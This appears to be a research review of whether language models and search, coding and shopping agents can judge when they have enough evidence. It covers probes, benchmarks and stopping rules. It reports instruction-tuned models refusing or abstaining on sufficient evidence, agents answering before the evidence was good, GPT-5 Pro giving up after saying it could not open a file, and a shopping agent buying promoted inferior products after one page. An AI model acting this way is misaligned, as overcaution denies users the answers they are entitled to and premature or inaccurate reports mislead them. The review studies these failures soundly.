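| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 91.1 | 56.1% | 59.1% | 59.5% |

The probe's F1 lead shrank from 36 points for the smallest model to 8 for the largest. Asking the models when to stop made the two smaller ones answer worse than they did with the full text, and the two larger ones slightly better.

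On average, the probe cut processed text by 25 percent and raised accuracy from 37.9 to 39.2 percent, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. The paper's figure of a 3.4 percent improvement is relative to the starting accuracy. With only 60 test questions per dataset, some of the gain could be chance.

The effect of model size was less consistent on texts of roughly 10,000 to 40,000 tokens. The 14B model answered 37.6 percent of questions correctly when asked whether to stop, 36.5 percent with the probe, and 35.0 percent with the full text. But asking took 10.5 seconds per question, compared with 8.1 for the probe and 9.0 for the full text. For the 70B model, asking lowered accuracy from 50.0 to 47.2 percent, while the probe raised it to 50.9 percent.

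The F1 scores also need a baseline, because a longer stretch of text is more likely to include the answer. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, as was roughly true in these datasets. A rule that always says "enough" after 40 percent of the text, regardless of content, would then score

Precision = (0.4 + 0.5 + … + 1.0) / 7 = 0.70

Recall = (0.4 + 0.5 + … + 1.0) / (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0) = 0.89

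F1 = 0.78

The probes beat this rule by about 9 to 13 points, so they probably detect something about the content. However, the 14B model's own judgements only match the rule's score, and the 1B model would have scored higher by always answering "enough".

The full texts always contained the answer, so the classifier only had to detect when it appeared and never had to recognize that it was missing. An agent's search, however, may never reach a file it needs.

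### Sufficient, insufficient or contradictory

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, included cases where the answer was missing and cases where the documents disagreed. They made three versions of each of 2,391 questions, with five documents per version:

- In the sufficient version, one document contains the answer and four are distractors on similar topics.
- In the insufficient version, all five are distractors.
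- In the contradictory version, one document contains the answer, an altered copy of it gives a different answer, and three are distractors.

The team replaced real names with invented ones so that models could not answer from memory. It then trained a probe on a single layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. The best layer was usually near the middle of the model.

The 16 models ranged from 90 million to 32 billion parameters. The probes identified the correct state in 69 to 91 percent of cases, where guessing would give 33 percent. The team compared them with four prompts that told the model to answer from the documents and to point out missing or contradictory evidence. Results for six of the models were as follows:

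| Model | Accuracy, best prompt | Accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny 90M | 35% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 82% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 80% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 50% | 91% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 67% | 90% |

Huq and colleagues found that small models, and models not trained to follow instructions, tended to answer every time, while larger models trained to follow instructions tended to refuse too often. OLMo 32B correctly identified an average of 97 percent of the insufficient cases across the four prompts, but only 41 percent of the sufficient ones. The probe on the same model correctly identified 93 percent of the insufficient cases and 86 percent of the sufficient ones.

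Model size is only part of the explanation, since Qwen3.5 27B, which lacked instruction training, did far worse when prompted than the much smaller Qwen3 4B Instruct.

The paper also reports up to 75 percent fewer false answers than with the best prompt, where a false answer means treating insufficient or contradictory evidence as sufficient. Its detailed results for three models show reductions of 63 to 71 percent relative to the average of the four prompts. For Qwen3 4B Instruct, the false-answer rate fell from 28 to 8 percent.

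This comparison favors the probe, which was trained on about 5,000 labeled examples and only had to classify the context as sufficient or insufficient. The prompted models had no such training and had to act on their judgement. Software scored them by searching their replies for set phrases. The prompts therefore tested behavior as well as judgement, and a model that recognized a gap but answered anyway, as Gemini did, would count as wrong.

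### Does a successful probe mean that the model knows?

A successful probe could be detecting a surface cue that correlates with sufficiency in the test data. For example, a document that answers a question may share more words with the question than a distractor does.

Huq and colleagues ran several controls to test whether the probe relied on surface cues such as word overlap. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 36 percent, and a text-comparison model not trained on the task scored 37 percent, both near chance. But the word-frequency classifier only adds up a weight for each word, so it can't detect whether the question's words recur in a document. Its low score therefore doesn't rule out word overlap. Training the probe on shuffled labels reduced its accuracy to 33 percent. This helps catch technical mistakes, but shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and surface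 cues, so it can't show which kind of information the original probe used.

The team also translated the documents in 60 examples into another language and back. Probes on two models still scored 83 and 80 percent, so they did not depend on exact wording. But only the contradictory cases contain two near-copies of the same document, so the probe might detect repetition instead of disagreement. Adding cases with two near-copies that agree would test this.

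A stronger control is to train another model to make the same judgement from the text alone. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to do this, and it scored 79.5, compared with 88.3 for the probe on that model. But in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), probes used to predict whether a model's answer would be correct did not beat every reader of the visible text across different questions, so a probe may be convenient without revealing anything that a good reader would miss.

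Probes also often do worse on new kinds of data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes to tell whether a passage answers a question. The probes were 85 to 90 percent accurate on the dataset they were trained on, but their accuracy on others varied widely. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found that a trained classifier's recall of unanswerable questions fell by an average of 30.2 percent on new datasets.

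Their simpler method lost only 7.4 percent. It subtracts the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones, which gives a direction v. The score for a new example with activations h is

Score = h·v / |v|

Here h·v is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in v, and |v| is the length of v. A higher score means the example looks more like an unanswerable question. The direction carried over fairly well between datasets, but the best cutoff differed.

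Xie and colleagues did not report testing their classifier on a dataset left out of training. Huq and colleagues tested theirs on RAGTruth, which has more natural examples but no labels for contradictory evidence, so they used only two states. Accuracy was 84 to 92 percent, but macro-F1, which weights both states equally, was only 0.63 to 0.65. Accuracy can mislead when one state is rare. If 90 percent of examples were sufficient, a classifier that always answered "sufficient" would be 90 percent accurate but have a macro-F1 of 0.47.

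Longer contexts also reduced accuracy. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B, trained on contexts of five documents, fell from 84 to 68 percent accuracy on contexts of 20. This matters for agents because their context grows as they search.

A probe that reliably detects sufficiency does not show that the model uses that information. As *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out, a probe may extract information that the model's later layers cannot. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes.

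Huq and colleagues copied the hidden state from one example into another with a different label. Probes on later layers then often predicted the first example's label, and 63 to 83 percent of the model's replies changed substantially. But a hidden state contains more than information about sufficiency, so other differences between the examples may have caused some of these changes.

Lavi and colleagues made a more targeted change, adding or subtracting only their direction. At full strength, adding it made models abstain on 96.8 percent of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2 percent of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced abstention to 19.4 percent on unanswerable questions and 2.0 percent on answerable ones. The direction clearly affects whether a model abstains, but the team had chosen it for how well it made the model say "unanswerable", so it may represent a tendency to abstain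 more than a judgement about the evidence.

A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes an experiment with 72 cases in which three methods failed to read the answer from a model's activations. In 5 of those cases, internal signals still changed the model's output.

### Probes on coding agents

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a probe for whether a coding agent has read enough of a repository. The code questions in *Knowing When to Stop* required finding and understanding one function among several, and the paper does not report a separate score for them.

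The closest study is *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), which recorded the activations of two models working on 1,231 repair tasks and trained probes to predict whether the current version of the program would pass its tests. The probes reached an AUC of up to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. With shuffled labels, the probes scored 0.5. On a benchmark not used in training, the probes for passing tests and for partial progress still scored 0.63 to 0.78.

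Probes could also predict the results of edits the agent had not yet made. For one model, the AUC for predicting whether the tests would pass 25 steps ahead was still about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other. This prediction might partly reflect whether the agent has read the code it needs, but it could also reflect how hard the task is. Silva and colleagues did not test whether the agents use the information that the probes detect.

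A probe for whether a coding agent has enough context would have to account for context length, since an agent that has read more is more likely to have enough. Di Cicco (2026) shows one way to do this in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. The probe in that paper predicted whether a model would write correct code with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. It still reached 0.842 after the linear effect of length was removed from the activations.

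*TACT* (2026) uses activations to detect when a coding agent keeps reasoning about information it already has, or makes tool calls without gaining new evidence. It then adjusts the activations to correct this. In a later test, *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) found that the method improved results on coding benchmarks by 2 to 7 percent. But an agent can repeat itself while a needed file is still unread, so detecting repetition doesn't show that the agent has enough context.

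Training a sufficiency probe for code would require labeled examples, which now exist. *The Missing Complement* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 test cases captured partway through coding-agent runs, with expert-checked lists of the code that each next decision still required. In a separate test with 52 repair decisions, replacing one required piece of code with other code reduced two models' precision in choosing where to edit by 11 to 12 percentage points. Feng and colleagues did not examine activations, but such pairs of complete and incomplete contexts would suit a probe because the two versions can be similar in length and topic.

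## SeekBench and SeekerGym: search agents that answer early or misjudge what is missing

After each round of results, a search agent has to judge its context again and decide whether to answer, search further or abstain. Two benchmarks examine these decisions. SeekBench, from September 2025, tests whether agents wait for good evidence before they answer. SeekerGym, from April 2026, tests how much of a topic agents can find and whether models can estimate how much is still missing.

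### How SeekBench rates evidence and answers

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, rated the results of each search in two ways. Results are clear (C = 1) if they are straightforward and concern one subject, and unclear if, for example, they mention two films with the same title. Results are sufficient (Q = 1) if they seem to contain the answer. The evidence state at turn t is the sum

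E(t) = C(t) + Q(t)

A state of 0 means the evidence is poor, 1 means it is partial, and 2 means it is good. Evidence is partial when the results are either clear but lack the answer, or contain the answer but could refer to more than one subject.

Three experts labeled 190 trajectories with more than 1,800 steps. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4.1-mini, whose agreement with the experts was 0.73, then labeled 28,493 trajectories from seven question-answering benchmarks. The team had removed ambiguous questions and those that agents could answer without searching.

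All six agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. One used the ordinary model, another added worked examples to the prompt, and the other four were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and earns rewards for good results.

Shao and colleagues compare each agent with an ideal rule, which is to answer if and only if the evidence is good. The calibration error of a trajectory is

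CE = Σₖ P(E = k) × |P(answer | E = k) − π(k)|

Here P(E = k) is the share of turns in state k, and P(answer | E = k) is the share of those turns on which the agent answered. The ideal rate π(k) is 1 for good evidence and 0 otherwise. Three short trajectories show how the score works:

| Evidence state at each turn | Agent answers at | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | Turn 3, as soon as the evidence is good | 0 |
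| 0, 1 | Turn 2, with partial evidence | 0.5 |
| 0, 2, 2 | Turn 3, one turn late | 0.33 |

The labels behind this score have a weakness, because the prompt for GPT-4.1-mini contains the agent's latest search query and its results but not the original question. Suppose the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born. A search for the director's name returns a clear and sufficient result for that query, so the evidence state is 2 even though the birth date is still missing. An agent that then looks up the date and answers has behaved correctly, but its calibration error is 0.5, the same as for an agent that answers with partial evidence. Four of the seven benchmarks consist of questions that combine several facts, so this problem could be common.

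### How often agents answered too early

The next table shows the share of trajectories with each kind of mistake. The answer score is the F1 between the agent's answer and the correct one.

| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Reached good evidence but never answered | Calibration error | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 | 33.5 |
| With worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 | 36.0 |
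| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 | 36.0 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 | 38.3 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 | 39.8 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 | 39.3 |

Every agent answered too early more often than it failed to answer. The four trained agents answered too early in 35.3 percent of trajectories overall, compared with 63.1 percent for the ordinary model. Calibration error hardly reflects this improvement, partly because it also penalizes every turn where an agent keeps searching despite having good evidence.

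The trained agents answered more often as the evidence improved, but they seldom answered even when it was good. With good evidence, ASearcher answered on 19.3 percent of turns, DeepResearcher on about 21 percent and Search-R1 on 8.5 percent. Shao and colleagues show the rates for poor and partial evidence only in a chart.

These low rates make the agents look more cautious than they are. An agent answers at most once per trajectory, and the average trajectory has about ten steps, or three to four turns at roughly three steps per turn. An agent that always ended with an answer would therefore answer on only 25 to 33 percent of its turns. Many of the turns with good evidence were also probably intermediate, like the search for the director's name.

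Waiting for evidence seems worthwhile. The trained agents were right 31.6 percent of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4 percent without supporting evidence. Some of this gap may be because questions with easily found evidence are also easier to answer. About two thirds of the answers given with good evidence were still wrong, which is less surprising if "good" often means only that the last search succeeded.

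The same weakness in the labels can hide early answers. An agent that finds the director's name and then guesses the birth date counts as having reached good evidence, so the true share of early answers on questions that combine several facts may be higher than the table shows.

The paper's appendix gives a much higher figure, saying that trained agents answered before reaching good evidence in 76.5 percent of trajectories. As described, this and the 35.3 percent can't both be right. An answer ends the trajectory, so an agent that answers before reaching good evidence never reaches it, and the two figures should be equal. The 76.5 percent can't be an average of the trained agents' rates either, since the highest is 46.1 percent. It may be a share of something else, but the paper doesn't explain it. The abstract of the later conference version (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives neither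 figure. The 35.3 percent is better supported because the paper defines it and breaks it down by agent.

Besides answering early, the ordinary model failed to use some of what it found. When Search-R1 wrote answers from the evidence the ordinary model had collected, without searching further, the answer score rose by 3.5 points.

SeekBench also scores the sentences in which agents assess what they know, usually to identify a gap. Such a sentence counted as grounded only if the search results contained near-verbatim support for every factual claim in it. The agent given worked examples scored only 0.28, which was comparatively high. But a correct remark about a gap can easily fail this test, because no passage states that, for example, a birth date is missing. The low scores are therefore only weak evidence that agents misjudge their gaps.

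Agents with poor evidence reached good evidence fastest when they refined the query or asked a follow-up question. Repeating the same query hardly helped, so noticing a gap is of limited use to an agent that then repeats its search.

### Incomplete lists from stronger agents

Stronger agents also return incomplete results. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems on 900 web research tasks, many of which require a complete list. One task is to find all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85 percent. Nothing on the web shows that such a list is complete, so an agent that finds no more countries has to judge whether it has missed any.

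The best system, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, had an average F1 of 81.9 percent but gave exactly the right answer on only 66.1 percent of the tasks. On another 10.3 percent it found everything but added wrong items, and on 10.0 percent it found nothing correct. On the remaining 13.7 percent or so, it found only some of the correct items. GPT-5 Pro had similar results.

GPT-5 Pro clearly stopped early on one task it failed, which was to list airports whose punctuality ranking had improved. It found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data, reported that it could not open the file, and stopped. Gemini's agent had the same problem, but tried other sources and got part of the answer. In general, though, Gupta and colleagues scored only the final lists, so a missing item could be due to early stopping, weak searching or a mistake in filtering the candidates.

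### How much of a hidden document agents find

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SeekerGym*, separated searching from everything that follows it. Each task has a hidden document, either a Wikipedia article or a survey paper on machine learning. The agent sees the topic and the abstract, then writes search queries to find the rest. Software returns every passage in the document whose text is similar enough to a query. The agent has ten rounds with up to ten queries each. Its completeness is

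c = passages found / passages in the document

This is recall, with the whole document as the gold context. The 120 Wikipedia articles average 46 passages each, and the 80 survey papers average 103.

Of the six models tested, gpt-oss-20b did best on Wikipedia, finding 42.5 percent of the passages, or roughly 20 of 46. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on the surveys, finding 29.2 percent, or roughly 30 of 103. The agents did not decide when to stop, so stopping early does not explain the passages they missed.

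Some of the gaps come from the search tool. For example, a precise query about the acceleration and weight of the Maserati MC12, a sports car, returned one passage from that car's article and would have returned nothing with a slightly stricter similarity threshold. The subject mattered even more, as models found 10 to 19 percent of the passages in biomedical articles and 40 to 68 percent in articles about cars. An article can also contain passages that a user wouldn't need, so 42.5 percent completeness does not mean that the agent lacked most of the important information.

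Kim and colleagues also varied what the model saw between rounds. The table gives completeness on Wikipedia for three of the models.

| What the model saw | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every earlier query with its results | 27.5% | 30.2% | 26.1% |
| Each passage found so far, once | 41.0% | 42.5% | 37.9% |
| The article's outline with the gaps marked | 57.6% | 50.8% | 42.2% |

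With the full history, the models' queries became repetitive after a few rounds. Removing the duplicates helped every model, although it also removed the record of which searches had failed.

The last row indicates how much an agent could gain from being shown where its gaps are. Qwen3 found 17 percentage points more of each article when it had an outline marking the position of each missing passage, but Gemini found only 4 points more. The outline didn't describe the missing content, so the model still had to guess what belonged in each gap and write a query that would find it.

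### How well models estimate what they have missed

In a separate test, Kim and colleagues took random subsets of each document's passages and asked the models what fraction of the document they had. The prompt included the topic, the abstract, the passages and the number of passages, but not the document's total. Every model saw the same 595 subsets from Wikipedia and 578 from the surveys. The test measures how well models estimate recall without seeing the missing material, which Kovrigin and colleagues' experiment could only examine indirectly.

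The paper does not report each model's average error. It gives q, a margin that contains about 90 percent of a model's errors, and R², which compares the estimates with a constant guess:

R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the true completeness, ĉ is the model's estimate and c̄ is the average of the true values. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always guesses the average scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0. The true values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so the typical (root-mean-square) error is approximately √((1 − R²)/12). The last column of the table uses this approximation.

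| Model | q, Wikipedia | q, surveys | R², Wikipedia | Typical error, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 22 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 28 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 31 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.57 | 0.56 | −0.38 | 34 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.53 | 36 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.74 | 0.72 | −1.55 | 46 points |

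A rule that ignores the passages and always answers "50 percent" would have a typical error of about 29 points and a q of about 0.45. Only gpt-oss-120b clearly beats it, and four of the six models are less accurate than the rule.

The models' errors also differed in direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash often judged a collection nearly complete when it held very little of the document, so an agent relying on its estimate would stop too early. GPT-4o-mini rarely judged a collection nearly complete even when it was, which would make an agent search too long. Qwen3 overestimated how complete half-finished collections were but recognized nearly finished ones. All six models overestimated completeness when they had almost nothing, much like the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study of document searches.

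Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best model at finding information in the surveys but the worst at estimating how much remained to be found in both sets of documents, so these are evidently separate skills. Kim and colleagues chose small commercial models to save money and tested no recent frontier model, so stronger models may estimate better.

### Correcting the estimates with a safety margin

Even a poor estimate can be useful if its usual error is known. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past errors into a margin for new estimates. In SeekerGym, it works as follows:

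1. Take n collections whose true completeness is known and which will not be part of the final test.
2. Ask the model to estimate the completeness of each one.
3. Compute the absolute error of each estimate, |c − ĉ|, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a 90 percent guarantee, set q to the error at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
5. For a new collection, report the range from ĉ − q to ĉ + q.

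Suppose there are 19 known collections with these errors:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.27, 0.29, 0.30, 0.41

The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is 0.30. If the new collection is of the same kind as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest known error is therefore at least 18 in 20, or 90 percent.

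The proposed stopping rule uses the lower end of the range. The agent stops when ĉ − q reaches a target that the user has chosen. With a target of 0.60, a search might go like this:

| Round | Model's estimate | Estimate minus q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 | Stop |

Without the margin, the agent would have stopped after round 2.

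The real margins are so wide that the rule would often be useless. An estimate can't exceed 1, so the lower end of the range can't exceed 1 − q. On Wikipedia, that limit is 0.62 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a user asked for 80 percent completeness, none of the six models could trigger the rule, so the agent would always search until its budget ran out.

Two changes could narrow the margin. The rule only needs to guard against overestimates, so it could compute q from ĉ − c instead of the absolute error. This would help with a model like GPT-4o-mini, which tends to guess low for nearly complete collections, but would do little for Gemini. Developers could also correct a model's known bias before computing q, since conformal prediction doesn't change the estimates and only measures how far off they may be.

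### What the 90 percent guarantee covers

The range is guaranteed to contain the true completeness in at least 90 percent of cases, on average, if the new cases resemble the ones used to set q. This holds even for a bad estimator, though its range will be wider. In SeekerGym's tests, all six models reached the 90 percent target on both kinds of document.

The 90 percent figure is how often the ranges are right on average across topics, not the share of the information that the agent has found. The ranges could be right nearly always for cars and much less often for biomedicine and still average 90 percent.

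The guarantee also doesn't apply specifically to the cases where an agent stops. Suppose an agent checks 100 collections, the range is wrong for 10 of them, and the agent stops searching in 20. Because the agent stops when its estimate is high, overestimates will be more common among those 20. If they include eight of the wrong ranges, the overall guarantee still holds, but 40 percent of the stops relied on a lower limit that was too high. Checking before each of up to ten rounds increases the risk of stopping on an overestimate.

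The collections in the test were random samples of passages, while a real agent finds the easy passages first. It might collect 20 passages on a car's engine and none on its sales, and that set could look either more complete or less complete than 20 random passages. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the margins may not carry over to real searches and that they have not tested the stopping rule in a live search. The collections also came from fairly few Wikipedia articles, about five collections per article, so the cases used to set q and those used to test it probably shared many articles, which would make the test easier than one on new articles.

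### Shopping agents that stopped at the first page

Agents in SeekerGym can't see how much they have yet to find, but agents can also stop too soon on a shopping site, where the page controls show that there are more results. *CAVEAT*, the September 2026 study of purchasing agents, gave agents requests that exactly one product met best, such as a request for the lightest laptop that satisfies certain requirements. Each simulated shop had two versions with the same products. One was neutral, and the other promoted certain inferior products through sponsored slots, favorable ranking and six other sales techniques.

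The hard set has five tasks, each with 2,112 products over 88 pages of results. The best product is never on the first page in the default order, but agents can sort and filter the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90 percent of runs in the neutral shop but in none of the 50 runs in the promotional shop. In those 50 runs, it always stopped at page 1 and bought a product that met the basic requirements, after seeing about 1 percent of the catalog. It had steps left each time, since no run in the study reached the limit of 250.

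A request for the lightest laptop is a strict test of whether an agent can tell when it has gathered enough, because the first page of results can't rule out a lighter laptop on the other 87 pages. The agent has to sort by weight or look through the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently do this, because it succeeded in the neutral shop with the same catalog. Its decision to stop depended on how the shop presented the products. One of the eight sales techniques made some products harder to reach, so the extra effort may also have discouraged it from looking further.

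Promotion made agents more likely to buy a product even when they would have noticed it anyway. In a test on an easier set, with about 70 products per task, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. When the product was in its normal place, agents visited it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they visited it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

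The study also tested ways to keep GPT-5.6 Sol from stopping early on the hard set. One was a longer prompt with instructions to search broadly and verify its choice. Another was a tool the agent could call before buying. To use it, the agent had to argue from evidence in the shop that its search was complete enough, and check whether any missing facts could change its choice. A third was a fixed written summary of the user's request.

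| Help given to the agent | Best product bought |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Longer prompt | 13.3% |
| Written summary only | 6.7% |
| Verification tool only | 66.7% |
| Summary and verification tool | 80.0% |

Each of the five tasks was run three times, so 13.3 percent is 2 of 15 runs and 80 percent is 12. The exact rates are uncertain with so few runs, but the gap is probably not due to chance. Longer searches alone do not explain the gap. The longer prompt multiplied the number of steps by 1.9, and the full set of aids multiplied it by 2.3. The tool resembles Serena's check for coding agents, but it requires the agent to support its answer with evidence. Sometimes the agent searched more widely before calling the tool, apparently because it knew the tool was available.

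## The failing-source experiment: agents that judge correctly and keep searching

GPT-5.6 Sol stopped shopping after one page out of 88. Agents also make the opposite mistake and keep using a tool that no longer returns anything useful. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) deliberately made search tools fail, then recorded separately whether agents recognized that the results were useless and whether the agents stopped searching. The agents recognized useless results almost every time, but most kept searching until they ran out of steps.

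### A search tool that fails on schedule

The questions came from HotpotQA, and each required combining two facts. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which held the needed facts. The agent could search the collection, look up the next sentence containing a keyword, or finish with an answer. It could take at most eight actions, including the answer. The basic prompt did not mention this limit or that an unanswered question would count as wrong.

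To make the tool fail, the team replaced a result with a paragraph from another question's collection. There were six schedules:

| Schedule | What the tool returns |
|---|---|
| Clean | Only real results |
| Persistent failure | Only useless results |
| Recovery (three versions) | One, two or three useless results, then real ones |
| Late failure | Two real results, then useless ones |

An agent does badly if it gives up at the first useless result and the tool later recovers, or if it never gives up and the tool doesn't recover. The overall success rate is the average over the six schedules.

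Four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters ran on 300 questions in most conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, the search agent trained with reinforcement learning, ran in fewer conditions.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy whether that result was "useful" or "useless" for answering the question, and then discarded the copy. The agent never saw this exchange, so it couldn't prompt the agent to stop. For agents that ran without help, the researchers collected these verdicts afterwards from the saved trajectories. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts came from a different run on the same questions.

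### Comparing agents at the same step

Success rates alone can't show why an agent stopped. Suppose the tool always fails. One agent answers after five useless results, another always answers at its sixth action, and a third answers only when it reaches its last action. All three have to guess from memory, so they may be right equally often, but only the first is responding to the evidence.

Counting the failures before an answer doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues first planned to compare how often agents answered after four or five failures in a row with how often they did after one or two. But when a tool fails from the start, the number of failures equals the number of results so far. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.50 on this measure, higher than the +0.44 scored by one that counted failures up to five.

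Their main measure, Δ, therefore compares histories of equal length. After five results, two agents might have seen:

- History A: useless, useless, useless, useless, useless
- History B: useless, useful, useless, useless, useless

The latest result is useless in both. In history B, though, the tool has worked once, so there is more reason to try it again. Different kinds of agents would behave as follows:

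| Agent | Answers after history A | Answers after history B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after five useless results in a row | 100% | 0% | +1.0 |
| Always answers after five results | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Waits for the last action | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Sometimes answers from the useful result | 0% | 40% | −0.4 |

Δ is a weighted average of this difference over decisions made after three to six results:

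Δ = Σₜ wₜ × [P(answer | A, t) − P(answer | B, t)] / Σₜ wₜ

The weight wₜ is n_A × n_B / (n_A + n_B), where t is the number of results so far and n_A and n_B are the numbers of histories of each kind at that step. Even an agent that counts perfectly to five scores well below 1 (+0.38 in a simulation), because that rule can't trigger an answer after only three or four results.

The test is whether Δ is clearly positive, as it should be if useless results make an agent more likely to stop. A negative Δ isn't necessarily a fault, since the useful result in history B may have helped the agent answer.

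### Correct verdicts and continued searching

The models rated the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Most did not rate every result useless, since four of the models rated a needed paragraph useful 77 to 98 percent of the time when it first appeared, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57 percent of the time. Search-R1, however, rated 89 percent of real results useless, so its ratings of the failed ones are little evidence that it recognized the failure.

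The table covers questions on which the tool failed throughout and the agent's verdicts reached five "useless" in a row.

| Agent, without help | Questions | Answered after that point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

Five of the seven agents therefore answered at most 7 percent of these questions. Search-R1 answered 18 percent, and most of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts were missing from the saved records. Qwen2.5-7B reached five useless results on fewer questions partly because it often made the opposite error and answered after just one.

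Stopping would have improved the agents' accuracy. When the harness forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it answered 114 of the 284 questions correctly. The three smallest models were right 15 to 17 percent of the time if they answered at that point, and at most 7 percent if they kept searching.

The open models seem to have made these judgements during the actual runs too, not only on the copies. They often wrote similar judgements in their thoughts, and these agreed with the verdicts on the copies 87 to 96 percent of the time. On 287 questions, Qwen3-8B wrote that five results in a row were useless, and it then answered one of those questions.

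The agents might also have believed that more searching would help. On another copy, the team asked three models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B overrated continuing, but Qwen2.5-7B overrated answering. Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favored answering.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, that a model becomes less objective about results when it wrote the query itself. They collected 245 cases in which Google's result summaries were all irrelevant, so the right move was to search again. Models did about 15 to 30 percent better when the prompt presented the results as outside information than as the product of the model's own search.

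However, that test scored the model's next action, so if a model correctly judged the results irrelevant but opened a page anyway, its judgement would look biased. In the failing-source experiment, the copied conversations included the agent's own queries, and the agent's verdicts were still nearly always right.

Those failures were also easy to recognize. A harder version instead returned paragraphs supplied with the question that shared its topic but didn't help answer it. The open models judged 84 to 97 percent of these paragraphs useless, and after five such judgements they gave an answer on 2 to 23 percent of questions. Poor judgement may therefore explain more of the continued searching when results look relevant than when they are obviously useless.

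A similar gap affects the decision to use a tool at all. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a calculator as necessary for a problem if the model got the problem wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. Llama 3.2 3B needed the calculator on 2,085 arithmetic problems but did not use it on 1,559 of them. Using probes, the team traced most mismatches between need and use to the step between recognizing internally whether a tool was needed and acting on that recognition. Probes give less direct evidence of what a model recognizes than a verdict the model states itself.

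### What each change to the prompt did

If missing information kept the agents searching, adding it to the prompt should have made them stop in response to the evidence. The table gives Δ for each change Zhang and colleagues tried on the open models. In the last row, the harness enforces the rule.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
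| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Budget stated | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stopping rule stated | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Price per call stated | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count shown | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not tested |
| Rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

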